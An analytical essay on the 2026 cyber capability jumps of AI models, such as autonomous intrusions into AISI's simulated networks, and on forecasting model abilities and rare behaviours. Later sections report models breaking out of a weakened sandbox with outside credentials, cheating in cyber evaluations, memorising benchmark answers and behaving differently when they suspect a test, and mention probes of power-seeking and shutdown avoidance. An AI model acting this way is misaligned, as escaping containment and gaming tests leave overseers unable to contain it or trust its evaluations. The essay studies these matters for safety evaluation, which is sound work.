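Outsiders trying to explain the largest capability jumps reported in 2026 have had to rely on test scores, release dates and whatever the developers chose to publish. Two of these jumps were in cybersecurity. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected partners, citing a large increase in its capabilities. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network that AISI had expected to resist attack for much longer.

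### How far ahead of trend was Mythos Preview?

Mythos Preview was clearly better than Anthropic's earlier models, but people disagree about whether it was better than they should have expected by April 2026. Analysts usually approach this by fitting a straight line through the scores of the best earlier models. They then convert the new model's height above the line into time:

months ahead = 12 × (score − trend value on the release date) / (points gained per year)

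If scores rise by 14 points a year, a model 2 points above the trend line is 1.7 months ahead of trend. A 3-point error in the score, which is typical for a leading model, changes that estimate by 2.6 months.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates its own version from a different set of benchmarks. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analyst's post from early May, estimates Mythos's lead in general ability and cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) covers only cyber skills.

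| Estimate | Skills | Whose models set the trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, as the analyst reads it | General | Anthropic's | 5 to 7 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | General | All companies' | 1 to 2 |
| *How good is Mythos?* | Cyber | All companies' | 0.75 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | All companies' | 7 (90% interval 3 to 13) |

Part of the gap between the two general estimates comes from the choice of models. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 155 on Epoch AI's index in February, when the industry trend that Epoch AI later fitted was at 157. That put Anthropic nearly two months behind the trend. A model that moved Anthropic from slightly behind the trend to slightly ahead of it would look like a bigger jump on a chart of Anthropic's models than on a chart of the whole industry.

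The analyst estimated that Mythos Preview would score between 160.4 and 161.5 on Epoch's index. Epoch's trend value for early April is 159.6, and its 90 percent range for the next leading model runs from 156.7 to 164.2. Nobody had exactly this forecast in April, because Epoch fitted the line to data from September. Still, Mythos Preview's general ability seems to have been well within the range expected from the trend.

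Single benchmarks can give a very different impression. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, which put it ten months ahead of the trend line. But the line was nearly flat because the best scores had barely moved for almost a year. OpenAI had reported in February that at least 82 of the problems were faulty, many of them because their tests rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would have scored at most 83.6 percent. Mythos Preview failed about 30 problems, so it must have passed more than 50 of the faulty ones. The analyst suspects that it had memorised some of the answers, although Anthropic says memorisation is not the main reason for the model's improvement.

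The two cyber estimates are harder to reconcile. Even at the top of the analyst's range, Mythos Preview was 2.6 months ahead, while Epoch's interval starts at 3. Yet the two roughly agree about GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April. The analyst put it 1.4 months ahead and Epoch about 3, both with wide margins. This suggests the disagreement has more to do with Mythos Preview than with the statistical methods.

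Epoch explains that the model had two versions. Some testers had an early checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 in cyber skills, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. The analyst wrote before AISI published its results for the stronger version.

Many of the benchmarks were also nearly saturated. Models were already close to the highest score they could get, so even a much better model would gain little. The analyst considered CyberGym the strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8. Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because some of its task descriptions are too vague. The two models' scores differed clearly on two newer, harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

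Epoch's figure is probably the better guide to the model that Anthropic's partners used. But it mostly reflects one skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and its interval runs from a modest lead to one of more than a year.

### The 32-step attack

Much of the attention Mythos Preview received came from one result. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a company network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The advance looks less dramatic when measured by the average number of steps completed, or when compared with Opus 4.6's best attempt.

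| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, first version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Steps in the best attempt | 28 | 32 |

Counting only finished attacks exaggerates progress, as exact-match scoring of long answers does. Opus 4.6 had already come within four steps of finishing, and on average it completed nearly three-quarters as many steps as Mythos Preview.

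Ten attempts per model is also a small sample. If the two models were equally likely to finish and three of the 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is some further evidence that Mythos Preview was the better model, but its being the first to finish is weaker evidence than it seems.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The checkpoint also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. AISI concluded that a notable jump can come from a later version of the same model, without a new model release.

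### A trend that AISI had to revise

AISI also tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, that length was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published the figure that December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026 AISI had revised its estimate to 4.7 months. A length of 16 minutes would grow to 45 minutes in a year if it doubled every eight months, and to 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months.

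Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends. AISI wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it couldn't tell whether these models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It had also warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction, and forecasts based on the curve would have been too low twice within six months.

AISI could tell from its tasks that the two models had beaten the trend, but not by how much, because too few of the tasks were long enough. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a task length.

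AISI also recalculated its 4.7-month doubling time leaving out one model at a time, and got estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore did not depend heavily on any one of the models AISI already had, but the fit could still fail to predict the next model's performance.

### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network with a planted route for the attacker to find. AISI wanted something harder, so it spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no planted route. To pass, a model had to obtain a particular administrator's credential, and AISI gave it only that objective, with no hints.

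AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs leave some doubt about the true success rate, because a model with a rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs 5 percent of the time.

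Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured network gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, though still no login credentials. The results therefore show what the models could do from inside a network, but are little evidence of whether they could have got in. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, in which case the error doesn't explain why that model failed and its successors succeeded.

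AISI listed several other limits:

- It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks.
- The network had automated protection but no security team watching it or responding.
- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems.

The National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on security, also urged caution. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. AISI, however, thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or human guidance could have produced stronger results, and calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling"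 in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

### What AISI expected

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer", according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). Reports differ on how precise this expectation was. The Hungarian news site Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) says AISI thought the test might last for months. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. A prediction with a date would be a much clearer failure, but the other reports don't mention it.

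All these reports appeared after the result, but hindsight bias would have made the result seem more predictable to AISI, so its admission of surprise is fairly credible. The admission also fits AISI's record on doubling times. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report based on AISI's statement, says that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year.

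AISI correctly expected models to improve but misjudged the timing. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models, and it built harder ones.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model's preliminary test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which a model can attack hardened targets without human help. These tests measured a model that already existed, so they don't show that OpenAI could have predicted the result before training it.

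### From none to all, or from 15 to 38 percent

The success rate on Zero Energy rose from 0% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, compared the same two models on a wider range of tests. The largest of these, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The success rates below come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the overall percentages are calculated from its counts.

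| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench: long, multi-stage operations | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |

This is still a large improvement. Success more than doubled on the two broadest tests in about two months, from one generation to the next. But GPT-5.6 Sol could already do some of the work, and GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium and hard challenges. Someone who had seen only Zero Energy would have underestimated GPT-5.6 Sol and overestimated GPT-6 Astra.

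The models' ability to evade detection hardly changed. Zero Energy had no security team to evade, so it mainly tested skills that had improved. The jump might have been smaller on a network with alert defenders.

Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on those labeled hard than on those labeled easy, so the labels poorly predicted how difficult the challenges would be for that model. The same problem could mislead forecasters who assume that a model must master easy tasks before it can do hard ones.

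A long run can also turn a moderate improvement into near-certain success, because the model can keep trying. Suppose an attack has five obstacles and the model has time for 50 independent tries at each. If each try has a 1 percent chance of working, the model gets past all five in about 1 percent of runs. At 10 percent per try, it gets past them in about 97 percent. These numbers are invented, and the real obstacles may have been quite different. Checking whether something like this happened would require knowing how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs, and a count of solved runs doesn't include that information.

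AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them and build their own tools, which it had not observed in its earlier simulations. This could be a real change in how the models work. But the earlier simulations had planted routes, so they gave models less reason to do original research. It would be more useful to compare the Astra models with GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy itself. If Sol also tried to do research but did it badly, the difference may be one of degree.

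### What could have caused the jumps?

Scoring is the easiest cause to test, because researchers can score the same attempts in more than one way. On The Last Ones, counting steps instead of finished attacks removes most of the suddenness but leaves a real improvement. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores. Cheating is less of a worry for Zero Energy, since a model could pass only by producing the correct credential.

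Testers have also varied how much computing a model can use during a test. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit. In a later study, AISI found that raising the limit changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. Recent models benefit most from a higher limit, so the size of a jump depends partly on the limit the tester chooses. But Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 when both had 100 million tokens, so a higher limit can't fully explain its lead.

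A ranking by cost could look different again. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 was four to five times cheaper per token than Mythos Preview, so the same money would have bought GPT-5.5 a much longer attempt.

Spending may also explain another apparent jump. Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that April's count was 142 percent above the 2025 level and May's was 262 percent above it. Mythos Preview had just become available to Anthropic's partners, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using it. With that much funding, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

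There is some evidence for this. The maintainers of curl, a widely used piece of software, had reportedly already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview then found only one more, of low severity, and raised four false alarms. Curl is a single, unusually well-checked program, so this doesn't settle the matter. A proper test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same budget and the same unexamined code.

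Reasoning training is a strong candidate to explain why AI capabilities have generally improved faster in recent years. Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 leading models without this training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to 13 leading reasoning models released from September 2024 onwards. The index rose by 6 points a year for the models without reasoning training and by 14 for the reasoning models.

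The timing alone doesn't prove that reasoning training was responsible, because companies changed much else in the same period. Epoch also treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models for comparison. Comparing two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning training, because the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary chat model V3 were built on the same base model. R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch's index and V3 scores 133.1. The difference of 6.6 points is about a year's progress at the older rate.

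But a faster trend doesn't explain why a particular model rose above it. Epoch counts Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol as reasoning models too. Their successors may have had more or better reasoning training, but outsiders can't see how much.

AISI thinks that cyber skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and in working independently, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The similar doubling times for cyber and software tasks fit this idea. AISI's estimate for cyber tasks before Mythos Preview was 4.7 months, and results from METR, a research non-profit, imply about 4.2 months for software tasks.

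The general index fits it less well. If cyber skills simply followed general ability, Mythos Preview should have been about equally far ahead on both, but the best estimates are seven months for cyber and one or two for general ability. General progress had not clearly sped up by the summer either. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, scored 162.5 against a trend value of 162.0, and no model in Epoch's data up to mid-August scored higher. Long attacks may magnify small gains in reliability, or the developers may have trained their models specifically on security work. Either would produce this pattern, and the published scores are not enough to distinguish between them.

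Model size is the simplest explanation and one of the hardest to check. Some commentators suspect that Mythos Preview is much larger than Anthropic's earlier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were called Sol, Terra and Luna, so the new name Astra might also indicate a different size, or it might mean nothing. The limited evidence available suggests that size can't fully explain the jumps. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better than the older one on AISI's simulations, and checkpoints of the same model normally have the same number of parameters. Further training therefore probably accounts for some of the improvement, although each version made only ten attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

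So far, testers have directly varied only the scoring and the computing budget. The DeepSeek comparison gives some support to reasoning training as an explanation, but only for general ability. Size, specialised training and general improvement all fit the facts, but AISI could not have used any of them to predict that GPT-6 Astra would succeed at Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol would not. These explanations fail even the mechanism test, one of the four tests for a hindsight explanation, because nobody outside the companies has seen what changed inside either model.

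AISI can answer some of the remaining questions itself. Mathur reports that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of Zero Energy's network and to start models both outside and inside it, which should show how much the setup error helped. AISI could also give GPT-5.6 Sol a much larger budget. Only Anthropic and OpenAI can vary how their models are trained. They could train a model of the new size with the old recipe, or one of the old size with the new recipe, and test it on the same networks. Neither company appears to have published such a comparison.

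## What can be forecast about the next model generation?

Forecasts of a new model's abilities have sometimes been accurate, mostly when the model was a larger version of the small ones used to make the forecast. How a model will behave is harder to forecast because it depends heavily on choices developers make late in training.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasts that the company made before GPT-4 had finished training. To predict the loss, OpenAI fitted the curve

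loss = a × C^b + c

to smaller models trained by the same method, where C is training compute. None of them had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without looking at any partial results, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs, using a benchmark called HumanEval. The pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that produce a working program. Across a set of problems, the smaller models roughly followed

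average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Suppose this average is 4.5 for a model with a ten-thousandth of the planned compute and 3 for one with a thousandth. Typical pass rates are then about 1 percent and 5 percent. Each tenfold increase in compute divides the average by 1.5, so the three remaining increases bring it to 0.89, a typical pass rate of 41 percent. This would look like a jump on a graph of pass rates. If each increase divided the average by only 1.4, the forecast would be 34 percent, so small errors in measuring the trend can change the forecast considerably.

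OpenAI's smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It published the curve for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. Forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

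The method works only when pass rates are above zero, so it can't be used on problems that the small models never solve. A new ability would be most noticeable on those problems.

OpenAI also reported a task on which the earlier trend gave the wrong forecast. In "hindsight neglect", a model reads about someone who took a bet and must decide whether it was worth taking. A bet with a 90 percent chance of winning $10 and a 10 percent chance of losing $200 loses $11 on average, so the right answer is no, even if the person won.

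van Duijn and colleagues explain why the task is misleading. The prompt starts with worked examples in which good bets always won and bad bets always lost. A model can therefore get every example right by checking who won money, and then get the real question wrong. Smaller models did worse on this task as they grew, a pattern called inverse scaling, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still.

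### Why loss is easier to forecast than a test score

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even though they come from the same probabilities as the loss. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the step in calculating these scores at which the connection with compute weakens. For each question in twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely scores followed training compute in five model families.

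They first measured the log of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this measure had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. That share fell to about 40 percent when they counted only the probability on the options offered, rescaled to add up to 1. It fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong.

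An invented question with four options shows what can happen.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.010 | 0.100 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.008 | 0.120 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.007 | 0.030 |
| Right option's share of the four | 40% | 40% |
| Answer chosen | Right | Wrong |

The larger model gives the right option ten times as much probability, but that option's share of the total across all the options is the same, and the model now gets the question wrong. Forecasting the score therefore also requires predicting how the probability of each wrong option changes. The Brier score doesn't solve this, because it also depends on the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to fit separate scaling laws for the wrong options.

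### Giving small models some help

When small models score no better than chance, researchers can make the test easier for them and work out how much that changes their scores.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, helped small models by fine-tuning them, which means training them a little further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher loss than models that had only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples the researchers used for fine-tuning, the earlier this happened. They described the scores with

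score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score at chance level, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^α + c

The researchers fitted both formulas together, then lowered D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is their forecast of when models will start to succeed without fine-tuning.

The team tested this on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the formulas to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored at or near chance without fine-tuning, and checked the forecasts against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. They predicted the starting point to within 0.1 in loss on all four benchmarks.

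To see how far ahead the method worked, they removed the most capable checkpoints and repeated the forecast. They could forecast the starting point on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The GSM8K result may be partly luck, because a forecast that used somewhat more capable checkpoints narrowly failed.

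An error of 0.1 is also larger than it sounds. Under the formula Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens would need nearly five times as much text to lower its loss by 0.1. The comparison is rough because OpenLLaMA was trained on different text. Still, a forecast could count as successful even if it were off by about as much compute as the whole lead.

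Snell and colleagues also made a forecast that nobody could check. Even the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16 percent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The team estimated that a larger model with the same training would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion.

van Adrichem and colleagues, whose forecast for GSM8K came within 3 percentage points, gave their help during the test. In one version the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden, and in a third a stronger model influences each word that it writes. The amount of help, H, can be varied smoothly from none upwards. Leaving aside a minimum score for very weak models, their formula is

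accuracy = L + (A − L) / (1 + e^−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of training compute, and L and A are the lowest and highest accuracies on the curve. Because H and C appear in the same sum, more help can make up for less compute. If half of the full help raises accuracy as much as a hundredfold increase in compute, a model trained with 10^20 operations and given that help should score about as well as an unaided model trained with 10^22.

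The forecast was based on models that had used at most 10^20 operations, and its target was a model that had used 10^23 and scored 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to models with up to 10^22 operations still missed that score by 12 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, including competition mathematics and the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, the median error was 4.3 points with help and 21 points without it.

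This is probably the strongest result so far for forecasting an ability that small models don't show. But the team chose the shape of its formula after looking at how whole model families behaved, including the largest models. It also focused on cases where some models in a family scored zero and others didn't. A forecaster with only small models doesn't know whether the next one will do any better.

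Jacobs estimated the critical Mach number from pressures measured at low speed, using a law that connected the two. But the methods that help small models are based on fitted curves, and Snell's team doesn't know why fine-tuning moves the starting point. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out an ability that is already there.

### How often do the trends hold?

A method can work well on a few benchmarks and fail on many others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They looked for scores that closely followed a curve such as

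score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Scores improved predictably with scale on only 18 of the tasks, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, varied too much to fit a curve, or suddenly began to improve rapidly.

The 39 percent figure refers to a particular kind of curve. A score that rises suddenly may follow an S-shape, which a different formula could fit, but it is hard to predict where the rise will begin.

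The trends also depended on seemingly minor details. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, which of two training datasets did better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or computer code. CommonsenseQA scores followed a clean trend in one study but rose and fell in another, which used fewer answer options. On a third test, one study appeared to show no trend only because its models were too similar in loss. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might overcome some of these problems.

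Later results support that. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and tested them on twelve benchmarks. They used nearly the same formula as OpenAI had for programming:

−log(accuracy) = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counted as zero. They fitted the formula to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used it to forecast the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was 2 percentage points, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K.

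Other methods first forecast the loss or the probability of the right answer and then convert that forecast into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues got better results by forecasting accuracy directly, because errors in the two steps compound. But they used only models that scored at least 5 points above chance, so their result provides little evidence about forecasting an ability before it appears.

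*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the training histories of many open models and predicts a model's later scores without relying on a chosen formula. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not trained on.

Forecasts of the loss can also be poor if the small models are badly trained. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. They couldn't find a reliable scaling law when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size. A scaling law was visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256. Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large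 ones, so a weak result from a small model may only mean that nobody had found good settings for it.

The team still warns against relying on extrapolation alone, because small errors in the fitted curve grow with distance.

All these forecasts are easier when the larger model has the same training recipe as the smaller ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method in which judges compare pairs of models' answers, and researchers use older models with known abilities to turn the comparisons into estimates for models released about half a year later. The method worked on many newer models but underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models of early 2025, which were trained differently. The researchers already had those models' answers, so even testing a new model doesn't guarantee a good estimate if the test is calibrated on older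 models.

A new model can also be close to the trend on one measure and well ahead on another. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi discusses Model 2, an unreleased Anthropic model. It was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capabilities index, which thezvi equates with about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent, compared with 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have trained Model 2 specifically for research, in which case a forecast based on the general index would have missed the most important change.

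### Forecasting rare behaviour

Small tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 requests, a test with 1,000 requests has about a 10 percent chance of catching it. Over a million requests, the behaviour would happen about 100 times.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, introduced a way to estimate such risks from a small test. For each request, the researchers measured the probability p that the model would respond harmfully. p can be well above zero even if the model behaved properly in the test. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest p, so the researchers needed to predict how high p would go in a much larger set of requests.

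For this they used extreme-value statistics, a branch of mathematics that hydrologists also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a shorter record. They first converted each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share that score above ψ falls roughly in a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The researchers found a and b from the ten highest scores in the small test. In a set of n requests, about one should be in the top 1/n, so setting the share to 1/n gives a forecast for the riskiest request:

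ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this back into a probability gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for programming, with the number of requests instead of training compute.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.01 percent chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The formula then gives these forecasts.

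| Number of requests | Forecast probability for the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider range of tests, including some that started from only 100 requests, 72 percent of the forecasts for the riskiest request were that close.

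A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some forecasts missed by much more. Over the wider range of tests, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests, did worse, averaging 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extreme-value method. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

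Jones and colleagues also tested how a model's behavior varies with its instructions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model roles such as sales or medical assistant, then asked it whether it would seek power, avoid being shut down, or copy itself elsewhere. The method predicted the highest probability of a bad answer to within 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the harder cases, where no instructions in the small test had raised this probability above one half. The questions had only two possible answers, and a model's answers may differ from what it does when it can act.

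This forecast covers more requests to the same model. It can't predict the next model's behaviour, because the values of a and b come from tests of a particular model and further training may change them. The method also assumes that later requests are like those in the test, which may not hold if attackers learn from their failures. The researchers checked it only on sets up to about 1,000 times larger than the original tests, while widely used models can receive billions of requests a day.

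### Behaviour from one model to the next

Recent Anthropic models show how much behaviour can change with training. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside it.

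| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The difference between the last two models is too small to distinguish from chance with this number of scenarios, but the drop in the rate from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding software flaws, so its lower rate probably doesn't reflect a lack of skill.

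Two ways of extrapolating from the first two Mythos models would have given very different forecasts for the third. The rate fell by 18 points, or nearly half, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. Another 18-point fall gives 3 percent, which is almost exactly right, while another fall by the same proportion gives 11 percent. Nobody could have known in advance which rule to use. The 18-point rule predicts a negative rate for the next model, so its success here was partly luck.

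Developers always try to reduce the loss, and they know that more compute will help, but there is no similar reason for a behaviour such as a model's willingness to leave a sandbox to rise or fall steadily with compute. Once a developer sees that a model leaves the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, the developer can train the next model not to. The developer might also make the behaviour more common by accident, for example if it rewards models for finishing a task but doesn't check how they did it.

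Outsiders would therefore need to know what a developer plans to change in training and how well the change will work. The published rates don't include that information. Outsiders also can't tell from the rates whether the new training taught Mythos 5.2 to respect limits in general or only in situations like these.

### When a model suspects a test

A lower rate could also mean a model has become better at recognising tests. The International AI Safety Report (2026) warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested than any recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

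Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for unspoken suspicions. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then rates the evidence that awareness of a test influenced something the model did. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, the judge found such evidence in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

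cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. A simple formula shows why the missing estimate matters. If s is the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, then

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios and never misbehaved in those. Its measured misbehavior rate of 3.1 percent would then imply a rate of 5.4 percent in the scenarios where it didn't suspect a test. If Mythos 5.1 suspected a test in 35 percent of the scenarios and never misbehaved in those, its corresponding rate would be 32 percent. On these assumptions, awareness of being tested can't explain most of the improvement. For Mythos 5.2 to have a rate of 39 percent when it didn't suspect a test, it would have had to suspect one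 in about 92 percent of the scenarios and never misbehave in those.

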